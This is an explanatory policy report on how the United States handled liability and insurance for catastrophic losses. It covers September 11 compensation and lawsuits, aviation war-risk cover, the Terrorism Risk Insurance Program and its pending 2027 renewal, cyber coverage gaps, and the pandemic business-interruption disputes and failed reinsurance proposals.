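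Plaintiffs in 96 death cases had sought about $1 billion in total, and almost all had settled by 2010. The last plaintiff, Mary Bavis, whose son died on a United flight, settled in 2011, twelve days after Hellerstein ruled that federal aviation rules, not state standards of reasonable care, would decide whether United had been negligent.

In 2010, businesses and property insurers settled $4.4 billion of claims for $1.2 billion, paid by the insurers of the two airlines and their screening contractors. The World Trade Center's leaseholder, which was claiming a further $13.7 billion, objected that the settlement would use up money available under the caps. An appeals court ruled that the caps limited liability and did not create a fund for plaintiffs to share, so the defendants' insurers could pay claims in whatever order they settled them. The Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, requires a court-approved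 plan for sharing the money.

The leaseholder had already collected $4.1 billion from its own insurers. Hellerstein ruled that it could recover at most $2.8 billion from the aviation companies, the price it had agreed to pay for the leases in April 2001. The leaseholder settled in 2017 for about $95 million.

Even if the families had received the full $1 billion they sought, these settlements would total about $2.3 billion, well below the two airlines' reported insurance cover. The cap may still have led plaintiffs to accept less. The fund probably did more than the cap to protect the airlines, because it removed nearly all the death claims.

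### Who bore the losses

Dixon and Stern traced $38.1 billion in payments to victims, their families and New York businesses:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $19.6 billion | 51% |
| Government | $15.8 billion | 42% |
| Charity | $2.7 billion | 7% |
| Lawsuits | None by 2004 | 0% |

The government figure leaves out aid to airlines and repairs to public infrastructure. If the airlines received their full $5 billion in grants, taxpayers paid more than insurers did.

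Businesses received $23.3 billion, nearly three-quarters of it from insurers. Small firms often had little insurance and recovered only a modest part of their losses. Insurers then withdrew from much of the market for terrorism cover on property, which prompted a federal reinsurance law in 2002.

Compensation for civilians who died or suffered serious injuries totaled $8.7 billion, or about $3.1 million each. The compensation fund provided 69 percent of this. The family of an emergency worker probably received $1.1 million more than a civilian family with a similar economic loss, mainly because of charitable gifts. Workers who lost income received $1.7 billion in total, and Dixon and Stern's interviewees considered them among the least well compensated.

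### The reopened fund

The original fund stopped taking claims in December 2003, but many people who had worked in the dust at the World Trade Center later became ill. Congress reopened the fund in 2011 for rescue and clean-up workers and people who had lived or worked nearby. Szymendera (2024), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, describes how the commitment grew:

- In 2011 Congress limited benefits and administrative costs to $2.775 billion and planned to close the fund in 2016.
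- In 2015 it extended the deadline by five years and raised the limit on benefits to $7.375 billion.
- In 2019 it removed the limit on total spending and allowed claims until October 2090.

In 2012 the official in charge of a related health programme also added more than 60 types of cancer to the list of eligible illnesses. A claimant must have spent a minimum time at the site, such as four hours for someone doing rescue work in the first days, but does not have to show which exposure caused the disease.

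By January 2024 the reopened fund had awarded more than $12.6 billion to nearly 56,000 people. *Average VCF Payouts for Victims of 9/11*, a law firm's page that cites the fund's annual report, puts the total at almost $14.9 billion by the end of that year, more than twice what the original fund paid. Congress had expected to settle the claims within a few years, but because illnesses were slow to develop, the commitment grew to almost ninety years.

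### War-risk insurance for later flights

The 2001 Act let the Department of Transportation insure airlines against war and terrorism at home as well as abroad. The department began selling insurance for damage on the ground in excess of the $50 million that private insurers still covered. It could also reimburse an airline for any rise in its private premiums since the week before the attacks.

In 2002 Congress told the department to add cover for aircraft, passengers and crew. An airline's total premium could not exceed twice what it had been paying the department that June for cover for losses on the ground. This cap did not vary with an airline's security or with new evidence about the threat.

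Congress had intended the programme to be temporary but kept renewing it. Cover for ordinary commercial flights ended in December 2014, when Congress let the authority lapse and airlines returned to private insurers. European governments had withdrawn similar cover by the end of 2002, so American airlines could probably have bought private insurance much sooner, although at a higher price.

The 2001 Act also limited liability for future attacks. For 180 days, the Secretary of Transportation could certify that an airline was a victim of terrorism and should owe no more than $100 million to people on the ground. The government would pay the rest. Congress moved this provision into the permanent aviation code through its *Airline War Risk Insurance Legislation* of 2002. The *2015 US Code* also lets the Secretary extend it to aircraft manufacturers.

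This was an indemnity, unlike the cap for September 11. If an attack caused $3 billion of damage on the ground, the airline would owe $100 million and taxpayers would pay the remaining $2.9 billion. But the Secretary could decide after the attack whether to grant the indemnity, so no airline could be certain of receiving it.

### Effects on security

The September 11 cap cannot have made airlines careless before the attacks, because nobody had promised it to them. It could affect later behaviour if companies expect similar treatment. The $100 million limit affects behaviour more directly, because airlines knew about it in advance.

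Suppose an airline faces a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage on the ground, and a security measure costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The measure prevents $5 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But if the airline expects to owe only $100 million after an attack, the measure reduces its expected liability by $50,000 a year. Like a reactor operator's losses, the airline's losses would not grow with harm to the public beyond that amount.

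Congress dealt with part of this problem in the *Aviation and Transportation Security Act* (2001), which made the federal government responsible for screening passengers. Liability was no longer needed to encourage airlines to screen well, but airlines still controlled other precautions, such as crew training.

Lawsuits may be a poor way to encourage such precautions anyway. *Optimal Liability for Terrorism* (2006) models which parties should pay after an attack, and often finds that unlikely defendants should pay damages to unlikely plaintiffs. Courts would struggle to apply such rules. The paper favours a public mutual insurance pool for likely targets, with direct compensation for victims. The 2001 fund compensated victims directly, but taxpayers financed it, not potential targets.

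### Why only these victims

Congress offered nothing comparable to the victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing or the 1998 attacks on American embassies in Africa. Feinberg rejects the argument, made by some defenders of the fund, that its beneficiaries deserved compensation because Congress had restricted their right to sue. He points out that Congress could have capped the airlines' liability without creating a fund and left the courts to decide whether that was constitutional. He also doubts that the terrorists' nationality can justify paying one bereaved family $2 million and another nothing. He considers the fund legitimate as a national response to an exceptional attack.

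Rabin is also sceptical of giving victims of terrorism special status. A family that loses a parent to an ordinary murder may suffer the same financial loss and have just as little chance of recovering it from the killer.

Feinberg advised Congress not to set up a fund for future attacks in advance, because he thought only the public feeling after such an attack could justify one. Dixon and Stern see a case for deciding earlier, because people and companies would know which losses they had to insure themselves and would find it harder to demand more help afterwards. But a government would then have less freedom to direct money to the greatest needs. Under the 2001 Act, the government kept that freedom, but Congress had to settle the terms in days, while the airlines that needed the money were threatening to stop flying.

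## Terrorism reinsurance in the United States since 2002

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government reinsures American businesses' terrorism losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the Treasury promises to pay part of the largest losses without charging a premium in advance. Congress planned the programme to last three years but has renewed it four times, and the Treasury has never made a payment under it.

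### How terrorism cover disappeared

Before September 2001, ordinary commercial policies covered terrorism, often because they did not mention it. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices, and reinsurers repaid them about two-thirds of that, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the Treasury that helps run the programme.

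Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their contracts. Insurers would have had to keep the whole risk, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too. Most states had agreed by early 2002 (Hemenway, 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*).

Insurers could not exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, which pays employees for injuries at work, because state laws require these policies to cover it, even when the attack involves nuclear or biological weapons. The policies have no limit other than the benefits each state sets. An insurer that covered thousands of people in one office tower could raise its price, keep the risk without reinsurance, or leave the market.

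Lenders usually require insurance on the buildings they finance. Congress wrote into the Act that the lack of terrorism cover "could seriously hamper ongoing and planned construction", as well as property sales and other business projects.

### The bargain

The Act requires every insurer in most commercial lines to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as its cover for other causes of loss. If a customer declines, the two can negotiate narrower cover. In return, the Treasury shares insurers' losses from a large attack.

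The Act does not regulate prices, so an insurer can meet its duty to offer terrorism cover while asking for more than the customer will pay. It can also decline to insure a particular building. Many insurers exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which the Act allows if the policy excludes those hazards generally.

The Treasury charges nothing for terrorism reinsurance until after an attack, whereas several foreign terrorism pools collect premiums every year. American insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from their customers from 2003 to 2025, none of which paid for federal reinsurance. That figure excludes insurers that companies own to cover themselves.

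### How a claim would work

The programme's current terms apply until the end of 2027. After an attack, the process would have six steps:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attackers must have been trying to coerce American civilians or influence the government, and the damage must generally be in the United States. The Secretary cannot certify an event with less than $5 million of property and casualty losses.
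2. Insured losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million across the industry in one calendar year. This is the programme's trigger.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned in the covered lines the year before.
4. The Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above its deductible. The insurer pays the other 20 percent.
5. Payments stop when insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, counting the shares of both insurers and the Treasury. An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing beyond that point.
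6. The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial policies.

Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of premiums has $700 million of losses. Its deductible is $200 million. The Treasury pays $400 million of the remaining $500 million and the insurer pays $100 million, so the insurer's total cost is $300 million. Above the deductible, each extra dollar of loss costs the insurer only 20 cents. This support gives the insurer less reason to avoid covering many buildings in the same district.

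The $200 million trigger can leave small insurers without federal help. An insurer with $50 million of premiums has a deductible of only $10 million. But if it lost $150 million in an attack and no other insurer had losses, the industry's total would be below the trigger and the insurer would have to pay everything. The Federal Insurance Office found that a significant number of small insurers could suffer losses above their deductible but below the trigger, and had not bought private reinsurance for them.

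### Who repays the Treasury

The law requires the Treasury to recoup federal money when insurers' own payments for the year fall below a threshold, $58.7 billion in 2026. The threshold is the three-year average of all insurers' combined deductibles. The Treasury must collect 140 percent of the federal money subject to this rule.

If an attack caused $50 billion of insured losses, insurers might pay $30 billion and the Treasury $20 billion. The whole federal payment would be subject to compulsory recoupment, so policyholders would repay $28 billion. If losses came to $100 billion, insurers might pay $45 billion and the Treasury $55 billion. Compulsory recoupment would then apply only to the $13.7 billion between the insurers' share and the threshold, and policyholders would repay $19.2 billion. The Treasury Secretary could choose whether to recover the remaining $41.3 billion.

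An attack as costly as September 11 would therefore probably cost taxpayers nothing in the end, if all the losses were in lines that the programme covers. Businesses would repay the money through a surcharge on every policy in those lines, including the policies of customers who refused terrorism cover.

The $100 billion limit matters more for a much larger attack. The modelling firm RMS has estimated that the worst nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attacks could cause insured losses of up to $625 billion. If the limit applied to all of those losses, policyholders would receive 16 cents for each dollar of insured loss. The Secretary would have to notify Congress and decide how to divide the available money, but the Act does not commit the government to pay the rest.

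### How renewals moved risk back to insurers

Congress has reduced the Treasury's share over time. The last row of the table applies each year's terms to the insurer with $1 billion of premiums and a $700 million loss.

| | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 | Since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide trigger | None | $50 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Deductible, as a share of premiums | 7% | 17.5% | 20% | 20% |
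| Federal share above the deductible | 90% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| What the insurer would pay | $133 million | $228 million | $275 million | $300 million |

The 2005 renewal introduced the trigger and raised the deductible. The programme at first covered only attacks by terrorists acting for foreign interests, but in 2007 Congress extended it to attacks by domestic terrorists. The 2015 renewal phased in the current trigger and federal share over five years. The 2019 renewal extended the programme by seven years and kept these terms unchanged.

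Insurers' exposure has kept growing since then because deductibles rise with premiums. The recoupment threshold, which tracks the deductibles, rose by 21 percent between 2024 and 2026. Part of this increase is due to inflation, which would also raise the losses from an attack. Congress has never raised the $100 billion limit, although consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2002.

### Why the Boston bombing did not count

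No Treasury Secretary has certified an act of terrorism under the programme. The best-known test was the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, when two bombs killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror, but the Treasury did not certify it.

The probable reason is the $5 million minimum. The bombs did little damage to buildings, and much of the insured cost was medical treatment paid for by health insurance, which the Act does not cover. A deadly and plainly political attack can therefore cause too little covered loss to qualify for the programme.

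In 2021 the Treasury clarified that when it measures an event against the minimum, it counts amounts that insurers do not have to pay because of policy exclusions or customers' deductibles, since the purpose is to judge the size of the event. It leaves these amounts out when it calculates whether losses have reached the $200 million trigger.

Certification also affects which policies pay. A customer whose policy covers only certified acts has to wait for the Secretary's decision. Some customers buy separate terrorism policies that apply whether or not the Secretary certifies the attack, but insurers cannot claim federal money for losses under those policies.

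### Who buys the cover and what it costs

In 2003 only 27 percent of commercial policies included terrorism cover. The share reached about 60 percent by 2006 and was 76 percent in 2025. The picture is less favourable when large policies count for more:

| Measure of take-up | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of premiums | 63% | 56% |
| Share of property policy limits | 75% | 41% |
| Share of liability policy limits | 68% | 77% |

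These figures exclude workers' compensation, where take-up is always 100 percent. Most businesses have some terrorism cover, but well over half of insured property value now has none. The Treasury's advisory committee on terrorism insurance suggested that part of the decline might only reflect customers moving between types of insurer. It could also mean large companies no longer think the cover is worth buying.

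A high average price is not why customers decline terrorism cover. About 31 percent of policies, measured by premium, include it free. Where insurers charge for it as part of a wider policy, it adds 2 to 3 percent to the premium. The average price in 2025 was $27 per $1 million of cover, compared with $554 under separate terrorism policies that qualify for the programme. Owners of likely targets tend to buy the separate policies.

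At the average price, a firm with $100 million of cover pays $2,700 a year. If its insurer halved that in return for guards and barriers, the firm would save $1,350, barely enough for a security camera. At the higher price, the same discount would save $27,700, which could influence some decisions about security. Private prices vary with location. For workers' compensation in 2025, the terrorism charge ranged from 0.3 percent of premiums in Vermont to 19 percent in Washington, D.C.

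Private reinsurers have returned as well. Treasury studies from 2006 to 2014 estimated their terrorism capacity at $4 billion to $10 billion. By 2023, insurers reported buying $76.6 billion of reinsurance for a single terrorist attack, and the total has stayed roughly level since. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one adds up contracts across the whole country, and one attack could use only those of the insurers it hit. Cover for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks remains much scarcer.

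### Was the programme needed?

The best evidence for the Act is that many insurers stopped covering terrorism in 2002, when regulators let them. It is much harder to show that the economy suffered as a result, or that the market would not have recovered by itself.

The broker Aon told the Treasury that the federal programme had reduced the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80 percent and raised take-up by roughly 130 percent. But prices would probably have fallen somewhat even without federal help, because insurers were rebuilding their capital in those years and no attack on the scale of September 11 followed.

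*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins, Lewis and Wei, 2004) found that thirteen events on the way to the Act's passage had mostly negative effects on the share prices of banks, builders, insurers, property trusts, transport companies and utilities. If investors had expected the Act to rescue construction and lending, shares in those industries should have risen as it came closer to passing.

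The economists suggested several explanations. The Act removed insurers' option not to offer terrorism cover, so it was at best neutral for them. For the other industries, the programme might have discouraged better private solutions, or led investors to expect less government generosity after the next attack because businesses could now buy insurance. In that case, the Act reduced charity hazard by replacing the hope of a rescue with a defined programme.

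The study is a useful check on the industry's claims, but it cannot prove or disprove them. Investors may have expected the Act long before some of the thirteen events, and other news moves share prices on the same days. The study also measures the value of companies, so it cannot show whether a particular building went ahead.

The Congressional Budget Office found in *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (2005) that the Act had little measurable effect on office building, construction jobs or large banks' lending for commercial construction. It has also warned that free federal reinsurance weakens owners' incentive to make their property safer, because it keeps the price of insurance below the full expected cost.

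The Federal Insurance Office saw no disruption as the trigger doubled and the federal share fell after 2015, which suggests that the earlier terms were more generous than the market needed. The insurers' association NAMIC warns that a significantly higher deductible or trigger would make terrorism cover a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest firms. Past changes came gradually and no attack followed, so they do not show how far Congress could cut federal support.

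A small market also exists without federal support. In 2025 insurers sold 3,865 separate terrorism policies outside the programme for a total of $212 million. These policies cost an average of $54,731, compared with $45,044 for separate policies inside the programme. The Treasury cannot tell how much of the difference is due to federal reinsurance because it does not know how much cover the policies outside the programme provide.

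The Federal Insurance Office concludes that private insurers still could not absorb terrorism risk alone. It relies partly on 18 public comments, most of them from insurers, brokers and large buyers of insurance, who all benefit from free reinsurance. Its conclusion is most convincing for workers' compensation and for nuclear or biological attacks. It is weaker for a conventional bombing that destroys a few buildings, because insurers and private reinsurers would already bear much of the loss.

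### The yearly data call

The Treasury tests this division of losses every year. Since 2017 it has required all but the smallest insurers to report their terrorism premiums, policy limits and reinsurance, and how many of their customers buy terrorism cover. A statistical company combines or anonymises the data before the Treasury sees it. Larger insurers must also estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack, an exercise that could be adapted for AI.

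Each insurer receives the location of a hypothetical attack, the number of deaths and injuries, and the extent of the damage. It checks these against its policies in force and calculates how its loss would be split between itself, its reinsurers and the Treasury. The 2025 scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack and a cyberattack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, which disrupted the cloud services that depended on them.

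Insurers estimated a total loss of about $14.6 billion in Ashburn:

| Who would pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | $4.99 billion |
| Private reinsurers, within those deductibles | $3.52 billion |
| The Treasury | $4.85 billion |
| Insurers, above their deductibles | $0.64 billion |
| Private reinsurers, above those deductibles | $0.58 billion |

The Treasury would pay a third of the loss and later collect about $6.8 billion from commercial policyholders, roughly 2 percent of one year's premiums in the covered lines. Only $1.6 billion of the loss would come from property damage and workers' compensation. Nearly all the rest would come from cyber policies, which bring in less than 2 percent of premiums in the covered lines.

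The exercise also exposed a weakness in the deductible. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, earn 5 percent of the programme's premiums but would have received $276 million of the $281 million in federal payments in the Newark scenario. A captive may cover one very valuable building for a modest premium, so its deductible is small compared with what it could lose. Some commenters to the Treasury have questioned whether captives bear enough of the risk.

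The data call shows the Treasury who would pay for a given attack. Without it, working this out after a real attack could take months. The data call does not show how likely an attack is, so the Treasury cannot use it to set a fair price for the federal cover. It also leaves out most lawsuits against third parties, because insurers have trouble predicting them. Such claims made up about 12 percent of the losses from September 11.

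### The gap for cyberattacks

In 2016 the Treasury confirmed that the Act applies to cyber policies in the lines of insurance it covers. If the Secretary certified the Ashburn attack, the programme would pay. Many other costly cyber incidents would fall outside it:

- Criminals who only want money are not trying to coerce the public or the government, so a ransomware attack may not qualify however much damage it does. A faulty software update, such as the one from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers worldwide in July 2024, is not an attack at all.
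- The Secretary may not know who was responsible. The American Academy of Actuaries (2026) expects great uncertainty about whether the Act applies after a major cyberattack, because identifying the attackers can take a long time. After the WannaCry attack of May 2017, the American government took seven months to blame North Korea publicly.
- Many cyber policies exclude war or attacks that states support. The Act does not require an insurer to cover for terrorism what its policy excludes generally, so these exclusions still apply after certification.
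- The programme does not cover professional liability insurance. Policies outside the covered lines account for at least 11 percent of the American cyber market.

Many losses are uninsured, so there are no insurer payments for the Treasury to share. WannaCry caused an estimated $4 billion of economic damage, but insurers paid only about $60 million. In the data call for 2025, cyber policies had combined limits of $1.9 trillion, compared with $159 trillion for property.

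The Federal Insurance Office has modelled insured losses from a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system. It built an artificial set of two million policies from the data of 61 insurers and ran 10,000 simulations. The average loss was $239 million a year. Losses reached $3.3 billion in the worst year in a hundred and $49 billion in the worst in a thousand. The office did not allow for policy exclusions, so insurers would probably pay less.

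Some critics want a separate programme for cyber losses. *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a public comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, sets out one design. Federal payments would begin once industry-wide cyber losses passed a set total, so nobody would have to establish the attackers' motives. Insurers would keep a deductible and a share of the losses above it, and would have to provide anonymised data on incidents. The scheme would not cover war or other risks that insurers already exclude.

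The foundation argues that cyber losses are unusually correlated because most companies use the same few operating systems and cloud providers. It expects AI models that find software flaws to make this worse, since a single flaw could expose thousands of firms at once. It also concedes that insurance has done little to improve security so far. Insurers mostly rely on what customers report about their own precautions, and seldom hold customers to those reports when they file a claim.

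Others think it is too early for federal cyber cover. The NAIC (2026), the association of state insurance regulators, told the Treasury that the cyber market had no general shortage of cover like the one after September 11. Insurance for ordinary cyber incidents is easy to buy, but cover for rare, very large ones is scarce. Extending the terrorism programme would cover only the large incidents that are politically motivated.

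### Where renewal stands

The programme is due to expire on December 31, 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to the end of 2034. Hemenway (2026) calls the margin overwhelming in *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*. The Senate passed its own bill with the same expiry date on September 28, without opposition.

The main known difference between the House and Senate bills concerns certification. The House bill would set tighter deadlines for the process, according to Recamara (2026), in *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*. The Senate bill, as introduced, changed only the expiry date. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reports that the versions the two chambers passed also differ on "key thresholds". The original bills did not change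 the deductible, the trigger or the federal share, so any difference in those would have come from later amendments.

The chambers must agree on one text before the President can sign it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Neither bill seems to have become law by early December, since neither appears on the White House's lists of bills signed on November 20 and December 2, 2026.

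The delay could affect customers well before the programme ends. A one-year policy that starts in February 2027 will run into 2028, when there may be no federal reinsurance. The Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism, which represents commercial buyers of insurance, says in *Business Coalition Submits Comments to Treasury on TRIA Effectiveness Review* (2026) that before earlier deadlines, some insurers added clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if the Act expired during the policy. Congress missed the deadline at the end of 2014, and the programme lapsed until the President signed its renewal on January 12, 2015.

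## Pandemic business interruption and the reinsurance proposals that failed

When governments closed businesses in 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, most owners had no insurance that covered the lost income. American insurers, brokers and legislators proposed several schemes for the next pandemic, some modelled on terrorism reinsurance. Congress passed none of them, and had already begun paying for relief through programmes designed during the emergency.

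### What the policies covered

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a firm loses while it cannot operate. Firms usually buy it with their property insurance. If a fire destroys a restaurant's kitchen, the property cover pays for a new one, and the business-interruption cover pays for lost profit and continuing costs until the restaurant reopens. An industry body estimated that 30 to 40 percent of American small businesses had this cover, according to *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), a report by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, an independent research organisation.

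Most policies paid only if "direct physical loss" or damage to property caused the interruption, and a closure order does not damage property. Many policies also covered closures ordered by a "civil authority", but usually only if damage to another property nearby had led to the order. Under common terms, that property had to be within a mile, and payments began after 72 hours and stopped after about four weeks.

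Many policies also excluded viruses. Insurers added these exclusions after the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance and Unexpected Risks* (2020). In 2006 ISO, which drafts standard insurance wordings, asked state regulators to approve a virus exclusion. Some policyholders later argued that insurers should not be allowed to rely on it because of what ISO had told the regulators. According to the National Law Review, one insurer replied that ISO had said openly that pandemics would not be covered and that the exclusion only made this clear.

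By November 2020, American businesses had filed about 210,000 claims related to the pandemic. Insurers had closed 84 percent of them without payment and 2 percent with payment, and had paid $420 million. Legislators in eleven states and Puerto Rico introduced bills to make insurers pay some or all of the losses anyway. The Constitution limits states' power to rewrite private contracts after the event, and no state had passed such a bill by June 2021.

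### The British test case

British policyholders did better because many had bought extensions that did not require physical damage. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct, brought a test case on their behalf. Eight insurers agreed to take part, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The result affected up to 370,000 policyholders and about 700 policies from more than 60 insurers, as Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021) records.

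Some of the extensions covered losses from a notifiable disease within a set distance of the business, such as 25 miles. Insurers argued that local cases had not caused the losses, because the government would have closed businesses nationally even without those cases. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument on January 15, 2021. It held that all the cases in the country had together caused the closures, so a business needed only one case within its radius.

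Other extensions applied when a public authority restricted access to the premises. The court held that an official instruction could count as a "restriction imposed" even if it lacked the force of law, as 36 Group's *Supreme Court Judgment on FCA'S Business Interruption Insurance Test Case* (2021) explains. The FCA said that many thousands of policyholders would now have their claims paid.

Insurers had probably expected the disease clauses to pay for local outbreaks, such as a case of legionnaires' disease at a hotel. Those losses are mostly independent, so an insurer can pool them. But the clauses also covered a national epidemic, in which thousands of policyholders claimed at once.

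### The American lawsuits

By the end of February 2022, American policyholders had filed about 2,227 lawsuits over COVID-19 cover, 1,974 of them involving business interruption. These counts come from a tracker at the University of Pennsylvania, as reported by Claims Journal (2022). In posts on the tracker's website, Bender and Baker (2021) recorded how judges ruled when insurers asked them to dismiss a case. The totals on October 29, 2020 were:

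| Ruling | Policy excluded viruses | Policy did not exclude viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 24 | 7 |
| Judge let the case continue | 5 | 9 |

Insurers won 83 percent of these rulings when the policy excluded viruses and 44 percent when it did not. The table overstates policyholders' success, because a judge who lets a case continue has not decided that the insurer must pay.

Outcomes also seemed to depend on whether a case was in federal or state court. By March 2021, insurers had won 90 percent of the dismissal rulings in federal courts but only 51 percent in state courts. Insurers had moved 358 of the 1,099 federal cases from state courts. The tracker's count of lawsuits is too low because many state courts have poor electronic records. In January 2021, Baker estimated that as many as 553 state cases were missing.

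Appeals courts then sided overwhelmingly with insurers. In a case about a dental practice, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a policyholder must show a physical change that requires repair or replacement. The policy paid for a "period of restoration", which would make little sense if there was nothing to restore. National Law Review's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) calls this view nearly unanimous among the courts.

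In December 2024, North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled for about fifteen restaurants whose Cincinnati Insurance policies did not define "direct physical loss" and did not exclude viruses. The court held that a reasonable owner could take the phrase to include losing the use of a dining room. One owner testified to asking an agent specifically about viruses, and the agent allegedly said the policy would cover them. Carrier Management (2024) counts this as the second state high court ruling for a policyholder, after one in Vermont. Cincinnati said nearly 20 state supreme courts and all 11 federal appeals courts had found no cover under its policy.

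On the same day, the North Carolina court ruled against Cato, a clothing retailer. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *COVID All-Risk Policies* reports that the court accepted that the closure orders could have caused Cato a physical loss, but that Cato's policy excluded contamination. A clear exclusion could therefore protect an insurer even in the state with the broadest reading of "physical loss". The restaurants' victory is unlikely to cost insurers much more, because the deadline for similar lawsuits in North Carolina has passed.

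### Monthly losses and insurers' capital

During these disputes, insurers argued that they could not have paid for the closures even if their policies had covered them. The main estimates were:

| Measure | Amount | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Closure losses of all American small businesses | $255 billion to $431 billion a month | American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) |
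| The share that fell on firms with business-interruption cover | $76.5 billion to $172.4 billion a month | Committee on Capital Markets Regulation |
| Insurers' premiums for commercial property | $6 billion a month | CNBC report |
| American property insurers' capital at the end of 2019 | $847.8 billion | Congressional Research Service |

If insurers had owed the amounts in the second row, they would have run out of capital after five to eleven months of closures. That capital also had to back every other policy they had sold, including cover for that year's hurricanes and wildfires. Foreign reinsurers paid part of the American losses after September 11, but a pandemic causes losses in their home countries too.

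APCIA, a trade association for insurers, had an interest in a high estimate and seems to have made this one early in the pandemic, when closures were strictest. A full year at the upper figure would be $5.2 trillion, about a quarter of American GDP. PropertyCasualty360 (2020), a trade publication, put insurers' shortfall at $995 billion a month, which would be more than half of average monthly GDP in 2019. These figures are too high to describe the whole pandemic, but even a tenth of the losses in the second row would have exceeded insurers' commercial property premiums.

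The cost of capital is a more lasting obstacle. If insurers promised to pay $750 billion in a once-a-century pandemic, their expected loss would be $7.5 billion a year, about a tenth of what they collect in commercial property premiums. But if they held the full $750 billion in advance and investors wanted an extra 10 percent a year for supplying it, the capital would cost $75 billion a year, more than all those premiums. A government can avoid most of this cost by borrowing after the pandemic starts.

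### Pandemic losses that insurers did cover

Life insurers had long planned for pandemics, and ordinary life policies pay whether a person dies of influenza or a heart attack. The standard formula in European insurance rules requires life insurers to hold enough capital for a year in which 1.5 more people than usual die per 1,000 insured. For an insurer with a million policies of $100,000 each, that is 1,500 extra deaths and $150 million of extra claims, or 0.15 percent of the total sum insured. American life insurers reported that death benefits rose about 15 percent in 2020, to $90 billion, and they were able to pay them. A closure order, by contrast, can produce a business interruption claim from nearly every restaurant in a country.

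Some event organisers had also bought insurance that specifically covered pandemics. The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament, reportedly paid about $2 million a year for such insurance from 2003. Press reports put its payout for the cancelled 2020 tournament at about $141 million, roughly four times its total premiums. Few organisers bought such cover, so insurers could limit how much they would owe in a single pandemic.

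Cover for other businesses was usually small. The Philadelphia Eagles, an American football team, had $1 million of cover for responding to communicable disease. The team's insurer said it had paid the $1 million and owed nothing more, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Tosses Philadelphia Eagles and 76ers Covid Loss Cases* (2024).

Businesses had shown little interest in larger policies. In 2018 the broker Marsh, the reinsurer Munich Re and the modelling firm Metabiota launched a product called PathogenRX, which covered income lost in an epidemic even if there was no physical damage. Nobody had bought it by the time COVID-19 arrived.

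### The American proposals

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act. It copied the structure of terrorism reinsurance, but its terms were more generous to insurers. The deductible would be 5 percent of premiums instead of 20 percent, and the government would pay 95 percent of losses above it instead of 80 percent. Combined payments by insurers and the government could reach $750 billion a year, compared with $100 billion for terrorism.

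The bill also made participation optional for insurers, but those that joined would have had to offer pandemic cover with all their business-interruption policies. It did not let the government recover its payments through a surcharge, so taxpayers would have borne the federal share permanently.

Under these terms, an insurer with $1 billion of annual premiums and $700 million of losses would pay $82.5 million, compared with $300 million after a terrorist attack. But a pandemic could produce much larger claims. With $20 billion of losses, the same insurer would pay about $1.05 billion, more than its premiums for the year.

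*Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms*, an advisory committee's chart published by the U.S. Treasury, put insurers' combined potential exposure at $47.5 billion a year. The limit would reset each January, so a two-year pandemic could cost them $95 billion.

Three trade associations, including APCIA, proposed the Business Continuity Protection Program instead. The Treasury would sell the cover directly. Insurers could help administer the program but would bear none of the risk. A business could protect up to 80 percent of its payroll and other operating expenses for up to three months. It would have to buy the cover at least 90 days before the President declared an emergency.

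Payments would follow a formula, without anyone assessing each loss. A closed restaurant with $100,000 of monthly expenses and the maximum cover could receive $80,000 on the first day of the emergency and again after 30 and 60 days. If every small business bought this cover, the government could owe $612 billion to $1.03 trillion, based on APCIA's loss estimates. The associations later added optional extra cover, mainly for larger businesses, with insurers paying 10 percent of the claims.

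Chubb's *Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020), the insurer's own plan, had separate parts for small and large businesses:

- A business with 500 or fewer employees would receive about three months' payroll, after a 14-day wait and without having to prove its loss. Insurers would have to offer this cover. A business could refuse it, but would then be ineligible for other federal pandemic aid.
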